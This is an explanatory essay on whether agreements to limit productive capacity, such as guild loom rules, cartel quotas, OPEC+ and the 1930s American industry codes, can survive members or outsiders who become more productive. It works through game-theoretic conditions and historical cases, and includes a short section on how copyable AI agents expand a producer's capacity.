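# Can agreements to limit productive capacity survive more productive defectors?

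## What is limited, and who breaks the limit

A capacity limit restricts how much a group of producers may make, how much equipment or labour they may use, or who may produce at all. The producers may agree on it among themselves, or a government may impose it. Guilds, the privileged associations of merchants and craftsmen that controlled most urban trades in Europe between about 1000 and 1800, kept such limits for centuries. Cartels, which are groups of independent producers who agree on prices, output or market shares, have also kept them, as have oil-exporting states and occupational licensing bodies. Some people now want to limit the development of artificial intelligence for the sake of safety. All these limits hold production below what the parties could manage, so a producer could gain by making more. The question is how long a limit lasts when that producer can also produce more cheaply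 than the rest.

In fourteenth- and fifteenth-century Bruges, a draper, the master of a cloth-making workshop, could keep no more than four looms, as Soly relates in *The Political Economy of European Craft Guilds* (2008). If one draper set up four looms that each did the work of several, he could make as much cloth as three or four of his neighbours together without breaking the rule. The neighbours could then buy the same loom, get the town to ban it, count it as several looms, or drop the rule. A real loom of this kind wove many ribbons at once, and *The Economics of Guilds* (Ogilvie, 2014) reports that most European governments shut out the cheap ribbons it made.

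### Looms, barrels and masters

The four-loom rule is a limit on inputs. Such a limit caps the equipment, hands or hours that go into the work, but not the amount of cloth produced. England tried the same thing by statute. *House of Commons Journal Volume 1*, on British History Online, records the third reading on 27 November 1555 of a bill on how many looms weavers might have. A limit on looms is attractive because an inspector can count them, but it depends on the amount of cloth per loom staying steady. A weaver with better looms can make more cloth without exceeding the limit.

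A limit on output restricts quantity directly, usually by giving each party a quota, the most it may produce or sell in a period. In April 2026 the oil producers' alliance OPEC+ held the United Arab Emirates (UAE) to 3.41 million barrels a day, although the country's national oil company put its capacity at 4.85 million, according to ENGINE's *UAE will exit OPEC and OPEC+ from 1 May* (2026). Better equipment does not raise the quota, so more capacity sits idle and the owner has more reason to resent the limit.

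Limits on entry restrict who may produce. According to Ogilvie, in seventeenth-century Paris, a city of half a million people, the metal-engravers' guild allowed at most 20 masters and the clockmakers' guild at most 72. A master clockmaker could double his output without breaking this limit, so the threat to it came from skilled clockmakers without a mastership. In practice, guilds combined all these rules, and the courts fined guild members both for exceeding quotas and for using forbidden techniques.

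### Cheats, outsiders and members who outgrow their quota

"Defector" covers anyone who produces beyond the limit, and it lumps together people in rather different positions.

A cheat is a member who accepts the rule and then breaks it, usually in secret. When the German weaver Hannss Schrotter had a female servant weave in 1669, against his guild's rules, the town court fined him about a year of a maidservant's wages. The economist George Stigler made cheating the centre of his theory of cartels in 1964. Once a cartel raises the price above the cost of making one more unit, every member wants to sell a little more than its share. *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006), a survey of the evidence on private cartels, starts from this incentive. A cheat wants the agreement to last, because the high price that makes cheating profitable depends on everyone else's restraint.

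Outsiders break no promise when they exceed a limit, because they never agreed to it. From about 1500, much of Europe's textile work moved to village weavers in the countryside, where no single town could enforce its guild's rules. The guilds could ask a ruler to suppress these weavers or try to bring them into the guilds. The threat from outsiders also grows with time. Levenstein and Suslow point out that a high cartel price gives outsiders a reason to enter, and every further year gives them another chance.

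Another kind of defector is a member that may have kept the agreement for decades, but whose costs fall or capacity grows until its old quota no longer suits it. The UAE comes close to this. Abu Dhabi, its largest emirate, joined OPEC, the older group at the core of OPEC+, in 1967. In 2025 the country produced 3.4 million barrels a day out of an effective capacity of 4.2 million (an official American estimate, lower than the national company's own figure). It had made some of the largest voluntary cuts in the group while its capacity was rising, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *UAE's exit from OPEC+ reduced the group's share of crude oil production* (2026). It left on 1 May 2026, and its energy ministry gave the country's "current and future capacity" and national interest as reasons, in a statement quoted in Connor's *UAE quits OPEC in shock move amid energy turmoil*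 (2026). By September it was pumping 470,000 barrels a day more than its quota would have allowed, according to MarineLink's *UAE Oil Exports Rise Since Leaving OPEC* (2026).

The UAE's exit from OPEC is an imperfect example of a more productive defector, because growing capacity is not the same as falling cost, and the exit came during a war with Iran and after years of disagreement over OPEC policy. Still, analysts at the consultancy Rystad Energy attributed it partly to cost and capacity. They expected producers with spare capacity to put market share above collective restraint as oil demand nears its peak, according to a note quoted in Axios' *What's next for oil after the UAE's decision to quit OPEC* (2026). A Rystad analyst made the same point about low-cost producers in particular in JPT's *UAE to Exit OPEC After 60 Years Citing New Market Reality*.

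### Why a better producer is a different problem from a cheat

Patience can deter members of an agreement from cheating. Suppose four weavers share a town that buys 100 pieces of cloth a month. Each piece costs 6 coins to make, and the weavers agree to sell 25 pieces each at 10 coins, so each earns 100 coins a month. A weaver who secretly undercuts the others takes all the sales and earns nearly 400 coins that month. The agreement then collapses, the price falls to 6 and nobody earns anything. Keeping to the agreement is worth 100/(1 − δ) coins, where the discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is how much a weaver values next month's profit relative to this month's. This is more than 400 when δ is above three quarters. With n equal members, the threshold is 1 − 1/n, the usual textbook condition, so each member has to be more patient when there are more members.

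Now suppose one weaver gets enough new looms to supply the whole town, and they cut his cost to 3 coins a piece. Inside the agreement he earns 25 × 7 = 175 coins a month. If the agreement collapses, he can sell all 100 pieces at just under 6 coins, a price at which the others cannot make a living, and earn nearly 300 coins a month for good. However patient he is, he will leave, because he is better off after the collapse that was supposed to punish him. In this example, his cost only has to fall from 6 coins to about 4.7 for him to prefer the collapse.

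The other three can keep him in the agreement by raising his quota to 43 pieces or more, which leaves them about 19 each and still some profit, or by making him a side payment to produce less. So a productivity advantage need not end a limit, but the others have to bargain with him instead of policing him, and they have to bargain again each time the loom improves. An outsider is harder to deal with, since he has no quota to raise and may prefer not to negotiate.

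The record of private cartels fits this fairly well. Levenstein and Suslow conclude that cheating occasionally breaks up cartels, but that entry by outsiders and the need to adjust the agreement to new conditions are bigger dangers. They add that unequal costs can leave members bargaining without an obvious price to agree on, but that a large low-cost member can also help a cartel survive by cutting its own output in bad times or by disciplining the others.

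How far the threat spreads depends on whether others can get the tool. Ogilvie quotes a fourteenth-century Catalan writer who feared that a shoemaker with new tools, making 70 shoes a day where others made 20, would ruin one or two hundred of them. At those rates, one such shoemaker would displace two or three others, so ruining two hundred would take many shoemakers with the new tools.

### What AI agents add to a producer's capacity

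Workers are easy to copy when they are AI agents, systems that use tools to pursue a task over many steps with little human direction. The usual measure of such agents is the "50% time horizon" from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It is the length of software task, measured by how long a human takes, that an AI has a 50% chance of completing (Fithian, 2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*). In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, published in March 2026, Cotra (2026) put the time horizon at about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and about five for a model released two and a half months earlier. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that by November, recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

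These numbers are imprecise. The 95% range around Cotra's 12 hours ran from 5.3 to 66, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in METR's own update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that the capabilities are getting harder to measure. The numbers also come from tasks with a checkable answer. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that at an 80% success rate, the task lengths projected from METR's measure are 33 times longer than those OpenAI's models manage in the company's own work, and 41 times longer than those at Google. The kind of work therefore matters a great deal for a capacity limit. AI already provides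 the extra capacity where a program can check the result, but people are still the bottleneck where someone has to decide what is worth doing.

Within those bounds, output can rise quickly without any hiring. A guild master who wanted to expand needed journeymen, who had spent years as apprentices. A trained AI model is a set of files, so its owner can run another equally skilled copy on any suitable computer. A large team of copies can split a job between them, and the owner can replace the whole team at once when a better model arrives. Growth is then constrained by computer chips, electricity and money instead of skilled people. A limit on employees would not restrain this growth, much as a limit on looms does not restrain the gains from a better loom. A limit on chips would restrain the copying, but not improvements that get more work out of each chip.

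Agents may also make agents improve faster. Newsroom America mentions a heavily redacted METR study according to which AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. If so, a party with a lead could widen it while the others are still negotiating over how far ahead it was before.

### Survival on paper and survival in effect

A guild or cartel can survive long after it has stopped limiting anyone. Levenstein and Suslow found cartels that existed on paper for many years but had little lasting effect on price. They also cite a British survey in which firms in some industries carried out their agreements only in part, or not at all. By 1600 the London guilds were losing the power to keep other citizens out of their trades, and they turned increasingly to sociability and business contacts. In a sample of 850 merchants active in the city in the late seventeenth century, only 38% had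 joined a guild.

A limit survives in effect only while output, equipment or the number of producers is lower than it would be without the limit. This is hard to establish because nobody observes the world without the limit. Good compliance may mean that the limit has stopped mattering. In September 2026 nearly all the remaining OPEC+ members in the Gulf region pumped less than their quotas, as MarineLink notes, but the war had nearly closed the Strait of Hormuz to their exports. Widespread cheating, in turn, does not prove that a limit has no effect. In 1706 illegal wigmakers in Paris were bribing guild officials with sums worth one to two years of a journeyman's wages, which they would not have paid if the rule had no force.

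The Bruges rule is an intermediate case. Wealthy drapers kept to their four looms and passed the extra work to other master weavers, who owned their own looms and wove at piece rates with wool supplied on credit. Soly reports that by the end of the fifteenth century most of the guild's members worked this way for a small group of drapers. The rule kept workshops small, but it more or less failed to limit how much one rich draper could produce, and drapers got around it without any new machine.

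### Restraint without an agreement

Restraint can also last without an agreement. In game theory, an equilibrium is a situation in which no party can gain by changing only its own behavior. A low-competition equilibrium is a lasting one in which the parties could expand or compete harder but none finds it worthwhile, perhaps because expansion costs too much or would provoke the others.

Writers on advanced AI have begun to use this vocabulary. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the race between the United States and China towards human-level AI as a series of strategic interactions. The essay *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) contrasts a future under one all-controlling AI with a future of many powerful ones in a more or less stable equilibrium. An arms race can also be a stable equilibrium, if each side would lose by slowing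 down alone. Schaeffer (2025), in *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025*, notes that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's talk there discussed competition that leaves every party worse off. A low-competition equilibrium also requires that no actor gains by expanding, and a large enough productivity advantage could let one actor gain that way while nothing changes for the others.

### Where opinion divides

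One view is that an agreement to limit capacity only delays more productive rivals, who eventually break the limit from inside or outside the agreement. Another is that governments can enforce the limit because they can fine, jail or shut out anyone who exceeds it. A third is that members can enforce it themselves by watching one another, punishing breaches and renegotiating shares when costs change.

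People who hold these views disagree about how long limits last, partly because they disagree about what to count. All of them can cite a rule that binds for forty years and then fails when a new machine arrives. They also disagree about whether law can stop a better method or only push it across the nearest border, where it may grow until the old producers cannot compete. AI has added two disputes. The first is whether AI agents might keep agreements more reliably than people do or might find quieter ways to break them. The second is how to monitor a limit. An inspector in Bruges could check a limit of four by walking into a workshop and counting, but counting the chips in a data centre does not reveal what they are running or how much work each one now does.

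## The case that more productive rivals break the limit

Economists have long doubted that agreements to hold back output can last. Stigler (1964), in *A Theory of Oligopoly*, assumed that sellers would like to restrict output together and asked why they so often fail. His answer was that "all agreements whose violation would be profitable to the violator must be enforced", which he treated as an axiom, and members can only enforce a price if they find out who has undercut it. If rivals have a 1% chance of discovering each secret discount, a seller who gives discounts to 100 customers has a 63% chance of being caught, and one who gives them to 1,000 is practically certain to be. A seller who needs to win over only a few big buyers runs a much smaller risk, so Stigler expected sellers to be more likely to break an agreement for large buyers than for small ones.

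His remedy was for members to fix market shares, inspect each other's output and make those who oversell compensate those who undersell, so that secret discounts become unprofitable. This deals with cheating, but inspection doesn't give a member a reason to stay if it would be better off without an agreement.

### The condition for keeping a quota

Game theorists later put a threat at the centre of the problem, in a line of work that Levenstein and Suslow trace to a 1971 paper by James Friedman. The four weavers who shared a town faced the simplest threat of this kind, in which one breach ends the agreement for good. To state the condition generally, call a party's profit per period the quota profit while it keeps the agreement, the deviation profit in the one period when it breaks it, and the competitive profit from then on. Keeping the quota is at least as good when

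quota profit / (1 − δ) ≥ deviation profit + δ × competitive profit / (1 − δ),

which rearranges to

δ ≥ (deviation profit − quota profit) / (deviation profit − competitive profit).

The top of the fraction is the one-off gain from breaking the quota. The bottom is the same gain plus what the party loses in each later period.

Each party has to pass this test separately. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) states the same condition for two sellers and notes that the agreement holds only if both are patient enough. An agreement's survival therefore depends on the member with the most to gain from leaving, and a productivity advantage can put a previously compliant member in that position.

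### One firm's costs fall

Suppose the price in a market is 100 minus total output, and two firms each have a unit cost of 40. They agree to make 15 units each. The price is then 70 and each firm earns 15 × 30 = 450, which gives them the highest possible combined profit. If one firm breaks the agreement while the other stays at 15, its most profitable output is 22.5 units. The price falls to 62.5 and the defector earns 506.25. If the agreement collapses, each firm chooses its most profitable output given the other's, which economists call Cournot competition. Both then make 20 units, the price is 60 and each earns 400.

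The threshold is (506.25 − 450) / (506.25 − 400), or about 0.53, which is easy to meet. If a period is a year and the firms discount at the interest rate, they would keep their quotas at any interest rate up to 89%.

Now one firm finds a cheaper method, and the quotas stay where they are.

| Unit cost of the efficient firm | Profit from its quota | Profit from breaking it once | Profit in open competition | Discount factor needed |
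|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 450 | 506 | 400 | 0.53 |
| 38 | 480 | 552 | 455 | 0.74 |
| 37 | 495 | 576 | 484 | 0.88 |
| 36.25 | 506 | 594 | 506 | 1 |
| 10 | 900 | 1,406 | 1,600 | none is enough |

A 5% cost cut already raises the patience threshold from 0.53 to 0.74. If the firm's cost falls by about 9%, to 36.25, it earns as much from open competition as from its quota. Below that cost, it earns more from competition, and no degree of patience makes it stay in the agreement. Under the quota, the firm's margin is 70 minus its cost, and its profit is 15 times that margin. In competition, its profit is the square of two thirds of that margin, because a lower-cost firm also sells more units. Competition becomes more profitable than the quota once the margin passes 33.75.

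When its cost has fallen to 10, the efficient firm earns more if the agreement collapses than if it cheats while its partner complies. After a collapse, it makes 40 units and its partner cuts its output to 10. The partner's profit falls from 450 to 100, so it needs the agreement most, but it has very little it can threaten the efficient firm with to preserve it.

The 9% figure is specific to this example. If the firms compete by undercutting each other's prices, a collapse leaves equal firms with no profit, so there is more to lose. The efficient firm then prefers the collapse only once its cost has fallen by a quarter, to 30, and only if it has enough capacity to serve the whole market. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission, gives a rule for price competition when buyers want a fixed quantity, in which a low-cost firm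 never accepts an equal share if the cost gap is more than half its own margin at the agreed price.

They find much the same with unequal capacity, which is closer to the UAE's position in OPEC+. When the smaller of two firms cannot supply the market alone, the discount factor must be at least as high as the larger firm's share of total capacity for the agreement to hold. A firm with three times its partner's capacity therefore needs a discount factor of at least 0.75, even when sales are divided in proportion to capacity, the arrangement most likely to hold.

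A bigger assumption is that the punishment is ordinary competition. *Optimal Collusion under Cost Asymmetry* (Miklós-Thal, 2008) shows that in price competition the other firms can threaten something worse. If the low-cost firm breaks the agreement, a high-cost firm sets its price equal to the low-cost firm's cost. The low-cost firm then has to match that price and earns nothing, and the threshold for two firms that split the market returns to one half, as if their costs were equal. The high-cost firm loses no money as long as no customer buys from it at that price, which is below its own cost. Miklós-Thal concedes that some readers will find this unattractive and describes other punishments that work when the firms are patient enough.

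To carry out such a threat in the two-firm example, the partner would have to put 30 units on the market, twice its quota, and earn nothing, just to push the efficient firm's profit down to the 900 it gets from its quota. To make leaving worse than staying, the partner would have to sell at a loss, and the efficient firm would have to believe that it would do so. A sufficiently stubborn partner might preserve the agreement this way, so the claim that patience cannot save it applies only to parties who respond to a breach by acting in their own interest.

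The prospect of a better method can also weaken an agreement before anyone has the method. Ivaldi and colleagues consider two equal sellers who compete on price, with a threshold of one half, and add a chance in every period that an invention drives one or both of them out of the market. If the chance is 20%, the threshold rises to 0.625. At 50% it reaches 1, and neither seller keeps the agreement, because they will probably never see the future profits from keeping it. The result is the same whether they expect the invention to come from one of themselves or from an outsider.

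### New quotas, or a payment to stand down

So far this applies to the old quotas, but the two firms can also set new ones. When the efficient firm's cost is 10, quotas of 33 units for it and 7 for its partner give a price of 60. The efficient firm earns 1,650 and the partner 140, both more than they would earn by competing. The arrangement holds at any discount factor above about 0.59, so the firms need to be only slightly more patient than under the original deal. But the partner has to accept less than half its old output and less than a third of its old profit. The limit is also looser, with total output rising from 30 units to 40, compared with 50 under open competition.

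Many other pairs of quotas would also leave both firms better off than competition, and the firms disagree about which to choose. One possible rule, which game theorists call equal relative gains, raises both firms' profits above the competitive level by the same percentage. Here it gives the efficient firm about 35.3 units and its partner 5.7, and each earns about 8% more than in competition. Martin, Normann and colleagues (2025), in *The Spoils of Algorithmic Collusion*, tested pairs of simple learning algorithms in markets of this type at seven levels of cost difference, from none to very large. Of the rules they compared, equal relative gains best described how the algorithms divided the profit. The algorithms could not pay each other, and the inefficient one never shut down completely, although that would have maximised their joint profit.

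People seem to find this harder, at least when they can't communicate. In *Collusion and bargaining in asymmetric Cournot duopoly*, an experiment with players who had unequal costs, those who could not communicate failed to cooperate and played roughly as the theory of open competition predicts. When they could talk, the high-cost players gained at the expense of the low-cost ones. So a more productive member will sometimes accept less than its cost advantage would get it, if the others can bargain with it.

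A side payment does better than any pair of quotas, because each unit the partner makes costs 30 more than it would at the efficient firm. If the efficient firm produces alone, it makes 45 units, sells them at 55 and earns 2,025. Competition would give it 1,600 and its partner 100, so any payment between 100 and 425 per period for producing nothing leaves both better off. A payment of 200 would hold even without a court to enforce it. If the efficient firm kept the money, it would save 200 once and lose 225 in every later period, so it will keep paying if its discount factor is above 0.47, compared with a threshold of 0.53 when costs were equal. The partner would comply at an even lower discount factor. Miklós-Thal finds more generally that unequal costs tend to make an agreement easier to sustain when the members can pay one another.

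Some illegal cartels have managed to make such payments. Miklós-Thal mentions Florida dairies that paid others not to bid for school milk contracts, and a cartel of New York rubbish collectors in which an undercover detective posing as a haulage executive paid more than $790,000 in dues and compensation.

The payment preserves fairly little of the limit. The original quotas held output to 30 units, a quarter below the competitive level of 40. After the buyout, the market produces 45 units, only a tenth below the 50 that competition would produce. Both parties should be satisfied if the limit was meant to raise profit, but the payment does not achieve the limit's purpose if that was to keep total output near 30.

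The deal also depends on both firms knowing each other's costs. A firm with a cost of 30 would like to pass for one with a cost of 10. Its partner would then expect to earn only 100 by competing and might accept 150, when competing would actually earn it 278. Athey's *Optimal Collusion with Private Information* studies sellers whose costs change every period and are known only to themselves. Production goes to the lowest-cost seller only if those with high costs give up market share, and in the most profitable schemes they get a larger expected share later in return. This gives sellers a reason to admit when their costs are high. It is less help to a producer whose costs are permanently higher, because it never becomes the lowest-cost seller.

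Somebody has to enforce the payments, or both sides must expect to keep dealing with each other for a long time. An illegal cartel cannot sue a member who stops paying, and Stigler noted that the authorities can easily detect fixed shares and the payments that go with them.

A side payment is most plausible when the productivity gap is large but has stopped growing. Suppose the efficient firm expects its cost to fall soon from 10 to zero. Its partner would then earn only 44 from competition, and the most the efficient firm would pay would fall from 425 to 322. The efficient firm would therefore rather sign for one period and bargain again, while the partner wants a long contract now. The partner's position may also weaken once it accepts, because idle plant decays and workers leave. The efficient firm would also offer less if it could commit to making 60 units before its partner chose its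 output. The partner would then produce nothing, and the efficient firm would earn 1,800 without paying anyone, so it would offer at most 225.

### Outsiders live off the restricted price

An outsider gets the high price without restricting its own capacity. Suppose a newcomer with a cost of 10 enters the earlier example of two firms with costs of 40 and quotas of 15, and builds enough capacity for 5 units. The members' best joint response is to cut their output from 30 to 27.5, and the price falls to 67.5. The newcomer earns 57.5 on each unit, about a fifth more than if the two members had been competing with each other, and can spend the money on more capacity. By the time it can make 30 units, the members' best joint output is 15. The price is then 55, the members share 225 where they used to share 900, and the newcomer earns 1,350 before paying for its plant. If the members keep making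 30 instead, the price drops to 40 and they earn nothing.

By limiting their capacity, the members therefore fund the producer that displaces them. When there are several outsiders, those that reinvest most grow fastest, so competition also tends to favor the producers least inclined to hold back.

Outsiders profit from a limit even if they are no more productive than the members. *On the stability of collusive price leadership* (d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues, 1983) models a cartel that sets the price while a competitive fringe of outsiders sells as much as it likes at that price. All the firms have the same costs, and each firm's cost per unit rises as it produces more. In this model the outsiders always earn more than the members, because they sell at the same price without restricting their output. In the paper's numerical example, a firm that leaves a cartel of all ten firms raises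 its profit by about 18%, even though its departure lowers the price. Other members then have reason to leave too.

The cartel does not disappear, however. Each departure lowers the price for everyone, and when few members remain, the next one to leave would lose more from the lower price than it would gain from selling freely. d'Aspremont and colleagues prove that with a finite number of identical firms, some cartel is always stable. In their example it has three members, whether the industry has four firms or four hundred. With ten firms, this cartel survives but has little effect, raising the price by only about 2%. Compared with competition, profits are 2% higher for the three members and 5% higher for the seven outsiders.

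The model covers a single period in which firms join or leave and no firm punishes another, so it probably exaggerates how far a cartel of equals would shrink. It also leaves out differences in productivity. *Cooperation in the Presence of an Advantaged Outsider* (Cheikbossian and Mahenc, 2012) adds both punishment threats and a more efficient outsider, which does what is best for itself each period while a group of identical firms restricts its output. If the group has five members whose unit cost is a quarter of the highest price any buyer would pay, and the outsider produces at no cost, the members' restraint in this model raises their own profits by 9% and the outsider's by 68%.

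As the outsider pulls ahead, the members are less tempted to cheat on each other, because there is less profit left to steal. But punishing a cheat becomes harder. In this model the members do so by flooding the market for one period and then going back to restraint, and selling below cost hurts more when their costs are further above the outsider's. A larger cost disadvantage therefore makes cooperation harder to sustain in small groups, while in larger groups the number of members is what matters. In the version published later, *On the Difficulty of Collusion*, Cheikbossian and Mahenc again find that a smaller group or a smaller cost disadvantage makes collusion easier. They point to lysine, an animal feed additive, where collusion among three Asian firms collapsed in the early 1990s when the large and more efficient American company Archer Daniels Midland entered.

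The vitamin cartels can be tested more carefully because investigators later obtained their records. From about 1990, the Swiss company Roche and 20 other makers ran cartels in 16 vitamin products, with quotas based on each firm's earlier share of world sales. *Measuring the Incentive to Collude* (Igami and Sugaya, 2021) used court and European Commission evidence to estimate costs and demand in four of these markets. It then calculated whether each member would still gain by keeping its quota, assuming an annual discount factor of about 0.8. By these estimates, members of the vitamin A, vitamin E and beta carotene cartels clearly gained by keeping their quotas until prosecutors ended the cartels in 1999. For vitamin C, the incentive had probably turned negative by 1995, when that cartel fell apart.

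The difference was partly due to a cheaper method from outside the cartel. In the mid-1980s, researchers at a Chinese government laboratory found a way to make vitamin C at lower cost and on a smaller scale, but the state controlled exports closely, and the method had little effect abroad for years. Then policy changed, and by 1995 more than 20 Chinese firms had entered the market. *Collusion Course* (Blumberg, 2022) reports that Sugaya told Stanford's business school it would have been very difficult to bring so many new entrants into the scheme. Demand weakened at about the same time, and the cartel might have survived either the new entrants or the weaker demand alone.

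Igami and Sugaya also simulated a merger between two members of the vitamin C cartel, the German company BASF and Takeda of Japan. If the merger had cut the new firm's costs by 5%, every member would have found its quota easier to keep, because the cartel would have had one fewer member. A cut of more than 25% would have made the cartel less stable than before, because the merged firm's interests would have diverged from those of its high-cost partners. These estimates depend on the assumed discount factor and on the assumption that a breach would bring back ordinary competition. The cartel's own communications suggest that its members did expect a breach to have that effect.

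### A low-cost producer as enforcer

A productivity advantage that tempts one member to defect also gives its less productive partners more reason to comply. In the two-firm example, the high-cost partner originally needed a discount factor of 0.53 to keep its quota. Once the efficient firm's cost is 10, a collapse would cut the partner's profit from 450 to 100, and a discount factor of 0.14 is enough. A cartel with one very productive member and several weak ones may therefore have only one likely defector.

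That member can also steady the others by cutting its own output when demand is slack. Levenstein and Suslow cite a 1997 argument by Mukesh Eswaran that such a "swing" producer keeps weaker members out of bankruptcy, which gives them less reason to cheat. The weaker members also cheat less in booms because they expect the same help in the next recession. Other economists have described Saudi Arabia as both a swing producer and a potential enforcer in OPEC. An enforcer can also deny profits to outsiders whose costs are no lower than the other members'. For example, a firm with a cost of 10 can hold the price at 40 by selling 60 units. It then makes 1,800 per period, while producers with costs of 40 or more make no profit.

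The enforcer earns more from punishing the other members (1,800) than it did from its quota of 33 units (1,650), so it may decide to punish them permanently and keep the market. If the other members cannot pay it to keep to the limit, they can match 1,800 only by giving it at least 89% of the group's total output. The limit can then last, but the other members will have nearly stopped producing. An enforcer with a smaller lead would accept less, but it would also be less able to discipline the rest. It is unclear in theory which effect is stronger.

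Real cartels are more uneven than the simple theory predicts. The economist Stephen Davies compared prosecuted cartels with cases in which the European Commission had worried about tacit collusion, meaning restraint without explicit agreement. The Commission's cases were nearly all markets with two fairly equal firms, and laboratory experiments on tacit collusion gave similar results. The prosecuted cartels had six members on average, often of very different sizes. Cartels that get caught may not be typical, and a large firm does not always have low costs. But the cartel members could talk to one another, so they could bargain over unequal shares, which firms colluding tacitly cannot do.

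## The case that governments can keep limits in place

In the two-firm example, the firm with a cost of 10 would not keep to its old quota however patient it was, because it earned 900 a period under the quota and could earn 1,600 under open competition. A government can reduce the firm's profit from open competition by fining it, seizing its equipment or shutting it out of the market. The other members then do not have to out-compete it.

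Taylor and Klein (2008), in *An Anatomy of a Cartel*, add penalties to the condition for keeping a quota. Leaving out the cost of complying, their version is

δ ≥ (deviation profit − quota profit) / (deviation profit − competitive profit + expected penalty)

where the expected penalty is the loss per period multiplied by the chance of suffering it. With a discount factor of 0.9, the efficient firm keeps its quota if it expects to lose about 756 a period, nearly half of what it would earn in competition. If it has a one in ten chance of paying, the fine has to be over 7,500.

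Closing the firm for good works better. At the same discount factor, about an 8% chance of closure in each period after the breach is enough to preserve the limit, and this only has to rise to about 11% if the firm's cost falls to zero. Patience once again helps to preserve the limit, because a patient firm cares more about losing its future profits.

### Why rulers enforced guild privileges

For guilds, a town or a prince usually imposed the penalty. Ogilvie argues that guilds lasted for centuries because their members shared the gains with these rulers. A guild's privilege earned its members more profit than they would have made in open competition, and they gave the ruler part of it in return for enforcing the privilege. Her later book on guilds draws on more than 17,000 observations of guilds in 23 European economies, according to a summary by the University of Cambridge Faculty of Economics.

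The argument holds only if the limit creates rents, members can pay the ruler out of those rents, and the ruler can enforce the limit against anyone who breaks it.

The evidence that guild members earned rents is fairly good. In the sixteenth century the Parisian grocers' guild charged a journeyman about nine years' wages to become a master. Two centuries later the city's furriers charged over nine years' wages even to masters' sons, who paid the lowest fees. A mastership may have brought social standing as well as profit, so the fees may not reflect rents alone. But after France abolished its guilds in 1791, tens of thousands of men and women applied to practise trades that the guilds had controlled, which also suggests that the guilds had kept people out. Some historians argue that guilds enforced their rules too poorly to have much effect. Ogilvie answers that even poorly enforced rules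 pushed competitors into a black market, where their costs and risks were higher.

In return for their privileges, guilds gave rulers gifts and loans, helped to collect taxes on trade and mobilised political support. Rulers often received the guilds' money before their tax receipts. One German weavers' guild spent the equivalent of 115 days of a master's earnings on lobbying and outside disputes every year between 1598 and 1760. Customers, employees and would-be competitors bore the cost of the guilds' privileges, but they were numerous and found it hard to organise. In 1776 the French finance minister Turgot told the king that guild conflicts were "one of the most abundant sources of profits" for people at the palace. His attempt to abolish the guilds failed.

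Rulers could punish even very small offenders inside their own territory. The state of Württemberg closed a widow's village shop in 1711 after the retailers' guild complained, and in 1742 a town court jailed a villager's wife for dealing in nails from elsewhere. A Bohemian court fined three villagers in 1662 for buying cheap clothes from tailors outside the guild. The third premise held less well in England, where the crown became reluctant to give charters to guilds outside London. Provincial guilds then had to rely on town authorities, whose power ended at the town walls.

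### The American codes of 1933 to 1935

The United States tried government enforcement on a large scale during the Depression. Under the National Industrial Recovery Act of June 1933, each industry wrote a "code of fair competition", which became law when the president signed it. Taylor and Klein count 765 codes and supplements. Violators faced a fine of up to $500, six months in jail or both, and each further day of violation counted as a new offence. Firms that complied could display the Blue Eagle emblem, and the government urged the public to boycott firms without it.

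In return, the government required every code to include higher wages, hoping this would revive demand. The average wage rose from 35 to 43 cents an hour in a year. This resembles the bargain between guilds and rulers, except that the government's share went to workers as higher pay.

The cotton textile code was one of the first codes. In *Executive Order 6206-A*, Roosevelt (1933) gave it final approval at the industry's request, and he dropped a condition that would have ended the approval after four months. An industry committee proposed further rules, and the government made them binding. One of these, in the National Recovery Administration's *Code of Fair Competition for the Cotton Textile Industry* (1934), limited mills that finished their own wide sheeting to running the finishing machines for two shifts of 40 hours a week each, so the machines stood idle more than half the time. The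 National Recovery Administration's *Codes of Fair Competition* lists separate limits on machine hours for makers of carded yarn, wide bed sheeting and fine goods.

A rule against night shifts is easier to police than a limit on sales, because a night shift is hard to hide. But like the four-loom rule in Bruges, it does not stop a mill from raising output with faster machines.

The steel code banned members from starting to build any new blast furnace or steelmaking capacity. Cooperation was probably easier because nobody can build a blast furnace in secret, and because firms had to file their prices and announce changes in advance, which let rivals quickly match a cut. The ban probably also helped by protecting every existing producer from new, more modern plants that other members might have built. These are inferences from the rules, and steelmakers may have had other reasons to cooperate.

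Macaroni makers found it harder to cooperate because their costs differed widely. Alexander (1997), in *Failed Cooperation in Heterogeneous Industries Under the National Recovery Administration*, argues that officials let majorities of small, high-cost firms impose codes on industries like this one. Those firms wrote the rules believing that the government would enforce them. Throughout 1934 the head of the macaroni code, G. G. Hoskins, begged officials to prosecute large firms he accused of breaking its price rules, but government departments could not agree whether the rules were legal. In January 1935 he wrote that members had come to believe his assurances about enforcement were "false".

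The macaroni code may still have had some effect. Using data on individual plants, *Did the National Industrial Recovery Act Foster Collusion?* (2014) finds that after the Act, macaroni prices became more alike, changed less often when costs did and stayed the same for longer. These are signs of collusion, but the gap between price and cost did not change. Makers may have coordinated their prices without earning more on each sale.

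Enforcement failed in many other industries too. By May 1935 local offices had handled 155,102 complaints, but only 564 cases had reached the courts, or about one for every 275 complaints. A $500 fine therefore meant an expected loss of less than $2 per complaint, although longer violations could bring more fines. Taylor and Klein argue that firms complied at first because they overestimated the risk, and defected as they learned how small it was. The compliance board in Lincoln, Nebraska, which resigned in December 1933, estimated that only 30% of local firms were following the codes, although almost all displayed the Blue Eagle.

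The emblem lost its value at about the same time. In a sample of eight newspapers, the share of advertisements displaying it peaked at 44% in the autumn of 1933, fell to about 22% by January 1934 and was around 5% in 1935. Weeks with fewer emblems also tended to have more complaints about firms breaking trade rules. Taylor and Klein admit that the causation could run either way, since an emblem is worth less when everyone knows its owners cheat.

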